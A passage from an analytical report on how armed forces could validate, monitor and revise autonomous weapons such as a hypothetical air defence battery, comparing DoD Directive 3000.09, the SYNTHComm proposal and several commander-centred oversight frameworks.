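The manual also requires each wing to appoint a primary and an alternate contact for this work. A 51st Fighter Wing supplement to the U.S. Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* assigns the electronic warfare officer's role to the wing's electronic combat pilot or a designated alternate. The published rules do not similarly assign anyone to check the battery's map.

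Even so, the Air Force has not found the process fast enough. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a newer approach, Agile Integrated Reprogramming, meant to better suit wartime timelines. Waterman (2024), in *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, reports that the commander of the Air Force's only Spectrum Warfare Wing went to a trade show looking for ways to automate key parts of the work. According to the manual, the 24-hour goal depends on how complex the change is, and it is probably realistic only for simple changes.

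The precedent transfers most easily to a weapon such as the Harpy, which attacks radars that match a stored library. However, a wrong entry in that library could send the weapon into a friendly or neutral radar, whereas an error in a jammer's data can leave an aircraft unprotected.

It works less well for learned models. An analyst can describe a radar by measurements such as its frequency and add an entry for it, usually without affecting most of the other entries. To train the battery's model to recognise a new jet, engineers need many labelled recordings, which may not exist in the first week. After retraining, they have to retest the model on every type of aircraft, including those it already recognised. Under a 24-hour deadline, they would probably skip some of those tests.

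### Which changes require new tests

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out when a change to a weapon requires new testing or review.

| What has changed | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system after initial operational testing | Appropriate tests to show that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible |
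| An operating state | Extra tests of how the system behaves in that state |
| The possible moves between states | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system |
| The environment, with the software unchanged | Monitoring that identifies when more testing is necessary |
| The weapon, through an intended modification | A legal review |
| An approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures, if substantially different | A new senior review before formal development and another before fielding |

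An operating state is what the system is doing, such as searching, holding fire or engaging. Programmers would change the possible moves between states if they removed a human step that the battery needs to go from tracking to firing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much testing such changes need.

A rule about changes to the system can fail to cover changes in how people use it. Hawley blames the loss of the F/A-18 on the combination of automatic mode and launchers on standby. That combination came from an order and needed no new software, so the directive's rules on software changes might not have prompted any test.

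The word "substantially" also allows a weapon to change in small steps. If each of five updates adds one type of vehicle to the target set, none may look substantial, but the fifth version attacks five types that the senior officials never considered. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they approved instead of the last one released.

A crew cannot ask for a new test every time it moves a threshold, so testers can validate a range in advance, for instance thresholds from 0.90 to 0.97 and zones of up to 25 km. The crew could then adjust the battery within those limits, and anything outside them would need new tests. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) already requires programme managers to state what will trigger new operational testing after a system enters service, and a force could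 include such limits in those criteria.

### A minimal change procedure

The two precedents provide most of what a force would need to change a learned model in a deployed weapon. Suppose an ally's training jets start flying from the airfield, and the analyst's morning count reaches 14 false identifications, above the alarm level of 12.

| Step | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Analyst | Sends the recordings, settings and software version to the battery's commander and a central engineering unit |
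| Temporary restriction | Fire control officer | Requires human approval for every track from the jets' training area |
| Diagnosis | Central engineering unit | Replays the recordings and finds that the model, not the map or the radar, is at fault |
| Fix | Central engineering unit | Retrains the model on labelled recordings of the jets |
| Regression test | Operational test agency | Compares the old and new models track by track, on aircraft and on missiles, using data the engineers have not seen |
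| Approval | A senior operations officer at the combatant command | Weighs the test results against the threat and signs |
| Release | Battery's commander | Decides when to install the model, and first runs it beside the old one without letting it fire |
| Rollback | Fire control officer | Restores the old model at once if the new one passes an agreed error level |

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. It needs as many trials as a first test to support the same claim about error rates. It must also cover missiles, in case the new model misses more of them.

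The fire control officer should be able to impose the restriction alone, but lifting it should require the commander's approval. The restriction does, however, slow the defence against a missile that comes from the training area. An expiry time, perhaps 24 hours, would make the commander review the restriction before it became permanent by neglect.

In its manual, the Department of Defense already tells test organisations to support returning to earlier versions or safer modes. But restoring the old model also restores its trouble with training jets, so the fire control officer has to bring back the restriction at the same time. The crew also needs to know which version is running.

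### Speed and independent checks

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2024), has said that the side that can fix and improve its software most rapidly and reliably will have the advantage in future conflicts. Speed and reliability conflict whenever a test delays a fix.

Whether to test a fix before releasing it depends partly on how quickly the analyst would notice a new fault, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the restricted battery has a 2 per cent chance each day of letting through a missile that automatic mode would have stopped. Over a three-day regression test, the risk is about 6 per cent. Suppose also that an untested fix has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a new fault, which would create a 10 per cent chance each day of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Releasing the fix untested then carries a risk of about 5 per cent if the analyst takes a week to notice the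 fault, or about 2 per cent if the analyst takes two days.

The comparison gives the two kinds of loss equal weight, and nobody would know the 1 in 10 figure beforehand. But it does show that a force that detects faults quickly has a better case for releasing fixes early. A force with poor monitoring should test for longer, although in practice it may be the one most inclined to hurry.

The Air Force manual handles this tradeoff by specifying which checks may wait. Reprogramming units must consider intelligence analysts' assessment of whether a hostile radar has really changed, but they do not delay a fix to wait for it. Emergency changes to mission data also go out before anyone has tested their compatibility with ground support equipment, though the changes themselves must still be tested in a laboratory. Postponing the compatibility test is a sensible way to save time, because a false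 alarm on a maintenance tester does much less harm than a bad entry in the data.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that the pace of operations tempts forces to give up continuous validation, and that decisions may then rest on the system's own outputs instead of conditions outside it. Retraining could cause this problem. If engineers retrained the battery's model on firing records that listed everything it had fired at as a missile, each mistaken attack would train the model to repeat the mistake. The training labels need to come from another source, such as flight records or wreckage.

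A reasonable division of authority would let the battery's crew impose restrictions and restore old versions immediately, and change settings within the validated range. New maps and codes would need a second person's check, which takes minutes. A retrained model should wait for a regression test by people who did not build it, even in an emergency, because the crew has no other way to find out what else has changed. The crew can temporarily restrict the system during the wait, which makes the delay more tolerable.

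### Weapons beyond reach after launch

None of this helps once a weapon has flown out of radio contact. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the argument that Aegis is a precedent for such weapons. He says a fair comparison would be to set an Aegis ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have the whole crew leave.

Weapons with no radio link can be corrected only before launch, so the length of the flight determines how long a known fault stays in use. If a unit launches ten loitering weapons an hour and each flies for six hours, up to 60 may be in the air when an analyst finds the fault. The commander can stop further launches but can do nothing about those 60. Limiting each flight to one hour would reduce the number to ten. When one of these weapons reaches its limits, its operator cannot give it more input, as the directive would otherwise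 allow, so it has to break off the engagement.

The unit can also refuse to launch any weapon whose software or target library is older than the latest approved version, and it can record which version each weapon carries. The commander could use that record to work out where the faulty weapons are likely to be and which friendly units to warn.

A radio link would allow late corrections, but an enemy could jam it or try to take it over. Hall raises the possibility that a cyberattack could give an enemy control of an autonomous weapon. A partial safeguard is to design the weapon to accept only in-flight commands that narrow what it may do, such as leaving an area or abandoning the attack. An enemy who forged one could waste the weapon but could not give it a new target.

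## How would Synthesized Command and Control build command authority into the software?

Limits written into a weapon before launch still apply when its operator can't reach it. Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, extends that idea to command authority in general. Engineers would put the commander's intent and limits into the software before an operation, and the software would apply them throughout. Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University who write in a personal capacity, have developed the proposal in a series of texts since September 2025. The early version mostly divides work among people, while the May 2026 version mostly describes the software mathematically, and it isn't obvious that the two are compatible.

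### Three elements and three roles

In the 2025 essay, SYNTHComm consists of performance standards, correction mechanisms and oversight functions. These correspond roughly to validation, anomaly detection and revision.

| Element | What it includes | Tasks it serves | Example at the invented battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standards | Live diagnostics, visible decision paths, and measures of accuracy, response time, adaptability and recovery from faults | Validation, and a baseline for anomaly detection | A maximum number of false identifications a day |
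| Correction mechanisms | Error prediction, automatic reconfiguration, ways for people to intervene, mission cut-offs | Anomaly detection and revision | Automatic mode switches off when the radar reports impossible speeds |
| Oversight functions | People with duties during design, deployment and use | All three | An officer who can halt an engagement |

The oversight element has three human roles. Architects encode the basic logic, operational commanders define the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in real-time contact with the system and can override or halt it. At the battery, the manufacturer's engineers would write the four firing conditions, the airfield's commander would set the zone and the tolerable risk, and the fire control officer would be the field supervisor. A continuous archive would record the system's outputs, its decision sequences and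 the operators' actions.

Synthesized Command and Control assigns responsibility for anomaly detection more clearly than the Pentagon's directive does, but it is weaker on validation and revision. The architects build the logic, but none of the three roles is an independent tester, and a supervisor who halts a bad engagement has no stated way to get the logic changed. Automatic reconfiguration raises the same problem as a model that keeps learning in use, because no officer approves the change. A force could reasonably allow it only for changes that restrict the weapon.

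*Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026), a later article in the Irregular Warfare Center's *PRISM* Vol. 11, No. 2, fills part of the testing gap. It calls for continuous testing with human judgement at every stage, live monitoring for drift, and periodic review by independent auditors. It would also bar from operational command any system that cannot clearly demonstrate how it reaches decisions. Taken literally, that rule would exclude the battery's learned identification model.

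An explanation would not be enough either. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) points out that knowing which data an algorithm weighted most heavily does not morally justify an attack. A force that accepted both arguments would have to give up many learned models and still find a person able to justify each use of force.

The *PRISM* article describes human control by position (in, on or out of the loop), function (such as planning, targeting or assessment) and time (from initialisation to the review after a mission). A staff could turn these categories into a grid and write a name in each cell. The battery's grid would have no name for checking the zone map overnight.

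### Five levels of autonomy

In April 2026 Annett and Giordano added a scale of autonomy, with a risk and a required form of human engagement at each level.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Main risk | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the data | Interpret and check the outputs |
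| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decides, with structured reliance on the AI | A narrower range of options | Question the model's assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Fixed intervention points and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spread over many people | Built-in ethical constraints and a structure for accountability |
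| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversees strategy, away from the action | Escalation, and actions nobody can attribute | Institutional control, validation before deployment, limits in doctrine |

In automatic mode the battery fits mostly at level 4, although its crew watches and can intervene, as at level 3. The table lists validation before deployment only at level 5, but a level 4 battery needs it just as much, so the requirements presumably accumulate from one level to the next.

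In Annett and Giordano's view, risk rises when human engagement weakens, and more autonomy does not by itself mean more risk. A system at level 2 on the scale could then be more dangerous, if its users approve everything, than a level 4 system that engineers have tested well and confined to a small area.

Commanders could move a system up or down the scale according to the mission. They would involve humans more deeply in high-risk operations and allow more autonomy in time-sensitive ones. Human checkpoints would be mandatory when a situation crosses a defined escalation threshold. But a missile raid beside a civil air corridor is both high-risk and time-sensitive, and the essay does not say which consideration should prevail, so whoever wrote the battery's orders would have to decide in advance.

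### The spectral model

The version of May 2026 describes control with a spectrum, a way of splitting something that varies into slow and fast parts. An audio engineer does this with bass and treble, then turns each up or down. Annett and Giordano would treat the behaviour of an autonomous system similarly, using three quantities:

- A(*f*) is the system's activity at each frequency *f*. Low frequencies hold what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy constraints, and high frequencies hold quick reactions to local conditions.
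- W(*f*) is a weighting that encodes authority. It sets how strongly each kind of behaviour comes through, given the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions.
- S(*f*) is the governed output, meaning what the system actually does.

They describe S(*f*) as the result of applying W(*f*) to A(*f*). The natural reading is multiplication at each frequency:

S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

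A weight of 1 leaves a behaviour unchanged, a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a weight of 0 removes it.

Suppose the battery's software adjusts its own identification threshold around a central value of 0.935. It moves the threshold by up to 0.02 either way over a day, as the general threat changes, and by up to 0.04 within minutes, as jamming starts and stops. The commander wants to keep the slow adjustment but reduce the fast one.

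| Band | Swing without governance, A | Weight, W | Governed swing, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, over a day | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Fast, over minutes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Both together, at most | 0.06 | | 0.03 |

The weighting narrows the threshold's possible range from 0.875–0.995 to 0.905–0.965, which is within the 0.90–0.97 range that the battery's testers might have validated. The software can still adapt without anyone's approval, and the commander's preference affects every adjustment.

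The article defines its symbols inconsistently. Its text defines S(*f*) as the system's realised behaviour, but the caption to its figure calls it "supervisory constraints". Frequency also changes meaning, from how often parts of the behaviour change to how much operational conditions vary. An engineer working from the text would treat S as an output to measure, while one working from the caption would treat it as an input that competes with the system's autonomy, with W adjusting the balance. A tester would have to know which of these two programs the designers intended.

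According to the caption, influence shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. At the battery, that could mean the commander's constraints had the least influence during a sudden raid.

### What would frequency measure in a weapon?

The two-band example works because a threshold is a number that can move up and down. But firing is yes or no, so it isn't clear what a weight of 0.25 on firing would mean. A rule against attacking airliners also has to hold every time. Annett and Giordano are extending the model with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The software might, for example, treat a situation as high-risk to degree 0.7 and tighten control to match. It still has to fire or not, so someone must choose the degree of risk at which it holds fire.

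A weighting controls even a number such as the threshold only loosely, because it scales a reaction without capping it. If an enemy's jamming produced fast swings of 0.10, the weight of 0.25 would cut them to 0.025, but the threshold could still fall to 0.89, below the validated range. A one-line rule that the threshold must never go below 0.90 would prevent this, and a crew could read and test it.

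Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. The helicopters' identification scores crept upward over a fortnight, so a weighting that preserves low-frequency components because they carry the commander's intent would preserve that drift too. It would also damp the start of a raid, which is abrupt, along with the jamming.

Multiplication also treats each frequency separately, so if the commander's intent is in the slow band, the equation does not let it restrain an action in the fast band. The restraint has to be in W, which must then depend on the mission and the surroundings, as Annett and Giordano intend. W would therefore contain the most important rules, and as new engagement logic it would need as much validation as the logic it governs.

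A commander's limits can still be built into software. The US Navy's Aegis crews already do this with doctrine statements, which contain explicit conditions and need no spectrum. The spectral model is a sensible metaphor for how software should adapt quickly to local conditions while the mission's limits stay fixed, but an engineer could not yet build a system from it.

Continuous checks seem more promising than continuous weights. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, point out that people in the current decision cycle observe their surroundings only a few times, mostly early on, so their information may be out of date by the time they act. They want machines to sample the surroundings much more often, within limits that people set. An officer who compares the battery's zone map with the airspace plan every six hours will leave an outdated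 map in use for three hours on average after a change. Software that made the comparison every minute would cut this to about 30 seconds. It would have to suspend automatic mode if it lost its connection to the plan, because the crew might otherwise assume that no alert meant the map still matched.

### Who would set the weights?

The May article extends command responsibility from individual decisions to the architecture that produces them. Under Annett and Giordano's proposal, command authority would cover how people configure and validate the constraints, and when the system moves from one form of control to another. If doctrine adopted this, a commander could not treat the battery's settings as a technical matter for someone else.

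The article does not name the post that would set W. A commander may be able to say how many friendly aircraft it is acceptable to endanger, but is unlikely to know whether that calls for a weight of 0.25 or 0.40. An engineer would have to translate that limit into a weight, and could make a mistake that the commander couldn't spot. In an earlier essay, Annett and Giordano warn that as autonomy grows, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes outcomes harder to attribute. SYNTHComm would move still more authority into the design stage, which could worsen this problem unless someone signs for each set of weights.

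The Army's command philosophy makes command authority harder to build into software. Under mission command, a superior states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026) presents SYNTHComm as a way to reconcile this philosophy with decisions at machine speed. It is a post on the Army's Mad Scientist blog, and its editor's note credits Annett and Giordano. But mission command relies on subordinates who can interpret the commander's intent when the plan no longer fits, and Annett and Giordano wrote in 2025 that AI could not yet interpret intent accurately. Someone would therefore have to work out beforehand what the commander would want in situations nobody has discussed.

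The number of possible settings adds to the testing work. If W had five frequency bands and ten possible weights for each, it would have 100,000 combinations. Testers could replay recorded traffic through many of them by computer, but could fly live trials of only a few. The directive calls for extra tests of each state a weapon can operate in, but a weighting that shifts continuously has no clear states to test.

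A workable arrangement would borrow from Aegis. Engineers would prepare perhaps four packages of weights and fixed limits, such as one for normal traffic and one for a mass raid. The operational test agency would validate each package and the switches between them. It would run the same recordings with the weighting on and off, and examine every track where the battery's decision changed. The battery's commander would choose a package and sign for it, and the fire control officer could switch only to a more restrictive one. This arrangement would keep what is useful in SYNTHComm but give up much of its continuous adjustment.

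### Does a person still approve each attack?

In 2025, Annett and Giordano wrote that systems that gather intelligence could have more latitude, but functions involving "target designation and engagement" would require immediate human evaluation and approval. They accepted that this would cause some delay, and argued that only people can assess proportionality and risk to civilians.

By May 2026, Annett and Giordano were calling the view that no machine should use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They proposed moving control from "episodic intervention to persistent governance". The abstract their university published also contrasts SYNTHComm with relying on episodic human intervention.

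The texts published in between and afterwards do not settle the matter. The *PRISM* article requires human oversight of every final decision on lethal force. It also cites Horowitz's view that insisting on real-time intervention makes a system too slow to be useful. In August, Murray and colleagues moved the human to a supervisory position above the decision cycle but kept direct human control at the point of decision. They wrote that giving machines control at that point would be "an unacceptable exchange". Their essay is mainly about cognitive warfare and does not mention SYNTHComm by name, but the passage concerns responsibility for the use of force.

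Most of this would be consistent if embedded constraints governed the intermediate steps and a person still approved the attack. The May article objects to a system in which a human makes only the final decision, because by then software has positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that limit the choice. It also rejects human approval at every intermediate step as too slow. But it also presents embedded guidance as an alternative to stopping at a crucial point to ask for human input, and the final approval is the most obvious such point.

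Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and the fire control officer needs five seconds to approve each engagement. Under the 2025 rule, which requires human judgement, the officer can approve only 12 and the battery holds its fire on the other eight. Under the May proposal, the battery would engage all 20 within its encoded limits.

A single approval for the whole raid would avoid the delay, and so would counting the order to switch on automatic mode as the human decision. Either would let Annett and Giordano say that a person had decided to use force. But warships already use Phalanx in the second way, and accepting it would make the 2025 demand for immediate approval mean very little. Annett and Giordano also say the Pentagon's directive establishes a need for human involvement in all lethal engagements by AI, which is true only if involvement includes activating the weapon.

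Doctrine would have to specify whether a person approves each shot, fire against each incoming raid, or each period of automatic fire, and the answer should probably differ between weapons. A single approval for a whole raid is defensible for a battery that fires at fast objects heading for an airfield, if it has the right information about friendly aircraft. A single approval is much harder to defend for a drone that searches a town for vehicles, because the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target may differ from one to the next.

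### Has anyone built or tried it?

The essays that set out SYNTHComm report no prototype, experiment or field trial, and the *PRISM* article calls it a "conceptual framework". Annett and Giordano's institute says their later journal paper, *AI Versus AI* (2026), proposes and defines a command framework combining human cognition and AI, but the institute mentions no test. Its notice of their handbook chapter, *SYNTHComm* (2026), also describes a model in which human intent and accountability stay primary while AI supplies speed and scale. No independent test or critique appears to have been published.

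*A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) comes closest to applying SYNTHComm. It fits SYNTHComm into the Military Decision-Making Process, the method Army staffs use to turn a mission into an order, and defines what commanders, staffs and AI systems should each do at every stage. Planning is a sensible place to start because a staff usually has time to discuss a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it. Success in planning would be weak evidence that SYNTHComm would work in an air defence battery, whose crew may have a minute or less to act.

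Researchers elsewhere have begun to test a related idea, adjustable autonomy. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes STAR-SKY, a simulation for studying how to shift tasks between people and machines according to factors such as workload, fatigue, trust and doctrine. It presents initial data from a pilot study. The data provide no evidence about SYNTHComm, but a similar simulation could compare SYNTHComm with simpler designs.

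In such a trial, experienced crews would face the same simulated raids with three versions of the battery: one with fixed limits, one that requires approval for every shot, and one with a SYNTHComm weighting. The testers would plant faults, including a friendly jet with a dead transponder, an outdated map and a slow drift in the scores. They would count wrongful attacks and missed missiles. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between wrongful attack rates of 10 per cent and 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need roughly 430 independent encounters with friendly aircraft for each version. If the weighting did no better than fixed limits, the force should keep the limits, because a crew can read them.

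## How would other proposals give the work to commanders and certified staff?

Someone still has to choose those fixed limits, and several proposals focus on that person. They rely on qualifications, orders and checklists, which armed forces already know how to write, whereas Synthesized Command and Control would build command authority into the software. The proposals share an older idea about when people control a weapon.

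### Control before the shot

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, places human control in a "central decision", the last moment when a person can influence what the weapon does. For a cruise missile that its crew can reprogramme in flight, this moment comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that hunts tanks by itself, it comes at launch. Whoever makes the decision needs to know the current situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation may change before the weapon strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and orders require. If doubts remain, planners can shrink the area, shorten the mission, narrow the types of target or cancel the attack. On this view, the weapon need not be able to tell soldiers from civilians, as long as people use it only where the results will be lawful.

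The central decision is harder to identify at the hypothetical air defence battery. In principle, the crew can stop each shot until the launcher fires. But when a raid leaves them only seconds to act, the central decision is the order to switch on automatic mode.

Many people shape an attack before that point. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners. One Pentagon specialist estimated that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. They analyse the enemy's forces, check the intelligence behind each proposed target and help confirm that it fits the commander's aims and the law. Software that chooses which images an analyst sees can therefore influence the target list even if it controls no weapon. Each decision limits the choices of the people further along, and Ekelhof warns that this could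 leave nobody accountable. Her analysis leaves out self-defence systems because they fire without an elaborate targeting process beforehand, so it fits a loitering weapon better than the battery.

Both authors make a good case for starting oversight with planners and intelligence staff, but they are less convincing on how errors would be noticed afterwards. In the assessment phase, staff mainly check whether the attack had the intended effect, so they may record the destruction of the wrong lorry as a success.

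### Deveraux's four pillars

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026), a strategist at the US Army War College, uses the argument to define staff duties. He thinks the Pentagon's directive sets out how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives little guidance on using one. He counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the directive. He wants new policy built on four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

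The Pentagon or the services would appoint a proponent for certification. Operators would earn an additional skill identifier, a code that marks a qualification beyond a soldier's main job. Deveraux would model the certification course on the one for joint fires observers, soldiers who can call for fire from more than one kind of weapon. That course combines academic study with graded, simulated missions. The Army already has an identifier for engineers of autonomous systems, but the new one would cover using the weapon in an operation.

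Deveraux would treat a trained and certified staff's planning of a lawful attack as the "appropriate" judgement the directive requires. He warns against reserving the decision to release a weapon for the secretary of war or a combatant commander, since that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. A joint task force or division could control weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could control less contentious ones.

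Some restrictions would apply everywhere, such as a ban on attacking people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Deveraux prefers a list of prohibitions because he thinks a list of permitted targets would make the weapons much less useful. Most limits would come from a checklist that the staff completes for each mission. It would cover flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may go without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase. The staff would also have to explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy is jamming radio links.

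Accountability deals mainly with what happens after an unintended engagement. Units would report the engagement and investigate it with a team that includes technical experts. Developers, trainers and other users would learn from a database of mishaps similar to the Pentagon's aviation safety system. Deveraux does not think every such investigation should end with the Army firing a commander or operator.

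### A drone bubble over a bridge

Deveraux applies the pillars to three hypothetical missions. In one, small armed drones form a protective bubble over troops or an important site and ram enemy drones and aircraft that enter it. The last column of the table gives invented orders for an infantry company using a bubble to guard a bridge at night.

| Pillar | What Deveraux asks for | What the company's orders might contain |
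|---|---|---|
| Certification | A certified operator in the unit or attached to it | One certified sergeant on each shift |
| Authority | An order stating when the operator may activate the drones | The company commander allows it from dusk to dawn |
| Restrictions | A zone for flying, another for scanning and attacking, and allowance for friendly aircraft | Fly within 1 km of the bridge, attack within 2 km, stay below 150 metres |
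| Accountability | Instructions for reporting unintended engagements and odd behaviour, and a detailed debrief | Report any attack on a friendly aircraft at once; debrief every morning |

The sergeant supervises the drones on a tablet and can redirect them or end the mission. But Deveraux would let the commander drop this supervision if the company comes under attack or risks being overrun. The sergeant could then join the ground fight while the drones carried on.

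That exception removes the supervisor at a dangerous moment. A company about to lose a bridge will probably call for helicopters, and the unsupervised drones may attack those helicopters. Deveraux accepts that telling friend from foe may be hard, especially under electronic attack, and relies on planning restrictions to deal with it. One restriction would have the software limit the drones to attacking objects too small to carry a person whenever the sergeant puts down the tablet.

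The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons used for local defence from senior review, but it isn't clear that a bubble still qualifies when its orders allow the supervisor to leave. Deveraux expects the first autonomous weapons to stay well away from friendly forces, which a protective bubble cannot do. His scenarios assume large advances in targeting and in managing swarms.

### Which pillar covers monitoring and revision?

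None of the four pillars gives anyone a standing duty to monitor the engagement logic, though accountability comes closest. The sergeant might see a drone chasing a bird, but nobody would be comparing this week's attacks with last month's. Deveraux expects many strikes to go unobserved in another of his missions, a coordinated attack deep in enemy territory.

One of Deveraux's smaller suggestions, adding items about autonomous weapons to a commander's critical information requirements, could do more. These requirements are a list of facts that the staff must bring to the commander at once. Deveraux gives no examples, but at the bridge, one could be "two attacks in a night on objects that nobody can identify". The staff would then have a reason to count such attacks, and the commander would have to decide whether to continue.

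Robert Work's principles for CNAS, on which Deveraux builds, require commanders to take appropriate action once they have evidence that a weapon may not be performing as expected, even if it has hit nobody. Deveraux borrows Work's list of causes for investigators to consider but does not repeat this duty. But Work does not assign anyone to monitor weapons for such evidence.

Revision gets even less attention. The company commander can redraw the zones for the next night. If the drones' classifier is at fault, its developers would learn this from an investigation and the database, but the framework gives nobody the authority to approve a corrected version and sets no deadline for one.

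### Weapons control statuses

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes extending air defence's three weapons control statuses (free, tight and hold) to autonomous weapons generally. The responsible commander would set the status according to how hard it is to distinguish targets in the area. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with few civilian ships, the commander might order free or tight. In central Tehran, the weapon would be on hold, and a human would authorise each engagement.

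The main attraction is that soldiers already know the terms, and each status is "a decision with a name and an owner". The article responds to critics who doubt that commanders would choose well by arguing that the country already trusts them with the same choice for human crews.

That reply is only partly convincing. A human crew under "tight" status has to interpret "positively identified as hostile" and may notice when a label doesn't fit, while software applies whatever test its programmers wrote. If the battery treats any score above 0.97 as positive identification, "tight" status offers no more protection than the score does. The commander also needs evidence about the environment, since civilian ships may return to a strait that was empty last week.

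Even "hold", the strictest status, permits firing in self-defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence, so a hold order might not have saved that aircraft. Doctrine would also have to specify whether an autonomous weapon on hold may defend itself without human permission.

Statuses would still be useful when someone finds a fault, because one order could move every battery in an area from free to hold. But nobody is made responsible for finding the fault, and changing a status doesn't change the classifier.

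### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses systems that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. It adapts the advance care directive, which a patient signs to tell doctors what treatment to give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide. Similarly, a commander would sign an advance control directive before a mission, after working through it with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators.

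The document would describe the weapon, the conditions it can handle, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. It would also cover safety, the recovery of damaged weapons and the records the weapon must keep.

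Much of the preparation would take place in simulation, where engineers would slow down fast engagements and speed up long, uneventful patrols to suit people. If 20 missiles reach the airfield in one minute, a replay at a tenth of the speed takes ten minutes and gives the commander 30 seconds to consider each one. The commander could then change the limits and run the raid again.

Devitt thinks this calls for a different kind of officer, an "autonomy commander", who needs patience and attention to detail more than courage under fire. Training would cover probability, hypothetical scenarios, and the weapon's reasoning and halting conditions. Each country would decide how much training to require. The officer who signs the directive would need to know the weapon intimately. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, a more senior commander would understand its main decision points and accept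 ultimate responsibility for using it.

During the mission, the weapon would compare what its sensors detect with the baseline in the directive and record any difference. Its commander would receive the record once communications resumed. Troops working beside it could watch its behaviour and intervene. The planning team would then use the results to update the directive for the next operation. This process shows more clearly than Deveraux does how an anomaly would lead to a revision, but it is too slow to correct a weapon already in flight.

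Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Research on medical directives has found that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients and doctors cannot foresee how an illness will develop. She replies that planners can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that the system will not later revise what they agreed. This helps, but even ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far more than any team will discuss. A sensible default is for the weapon to break off in any situation the directive does not describe, but a learned model may fail to recognise such a situation.

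A directive can also become a form that people sign without reading. A medical directive carries less weight when it follows a single hurried conversation than when it follows sustained discussion with experts. Devitt applies this standard to commanders, arguing that someone who received only part of the relevant information has not made a responsible choice. An inspector could check how well informed a commander was by asking which simulations they attended and what changed as a result.

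### Five draft procedures from Australia

The proposals from The Cove are the closest to something a unit could try next week. Its article imagines a commander at 2.47 am who has 90 seconds to decide on a strike. An ally supplied the AI model, which gives a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article drafts five procedures for such moments:

- the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item;
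- staff flag a recommendation if a partner supplied it, if engineers recently updated the model or if nobody can trace the training data;
- a second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk;
- the legal officer asks five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI;
- after an AI-derived strike, staff record the model, score, checks and flags for later review.

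Each unit would decide details such as who has the authority, what threshold applies, how much delay is acceptable and what record to keep. The flag is the weakest of the five because it changes only the paperwork and the later review, without stopping the strike.

The drafts concern recommendations that a person approves, so a force would have to adapt them for weapons that select their own targets. At the battery, the exchange could happen whenever someone activates automatic mode. The fire control officer would read out the software version, threshold, zone map date and any known faults. A commander who had the current airspace plan would then notice an outdated map before the battery fired.

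The Cove also suggests that Defence publish a 45-cell grid of standards covering five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI. Its proposal for a new legal review when engineers update, retrain or replace a model is more urgent. That would involve lawyers in revisions as well as in the original purchase.

### Who would hold each task?

| | Four pillars | Control statuses | Advance directive | Australian drafts | NATO targeting cycle |
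|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Certified planners use a checklist; testers do the rest | Commander judges how hard targets are to distinguish | Commander and experts, in simulation | Legal officer and sometimes a second officer, for each strike | Intelligence staff, lawyers and planners |
| Anomaly detection | Operator, when free to watch | Nobody named | The weapon, and any troops beside it | Operator reads out warnings; reviewers study records | Assessment staff, after the attack |
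| Revision | Nobody named; developers receive lessons | Commander changes the status only | Planning team, before the next mission | Reviews feed into doctrine | Planners, in the next cycle |
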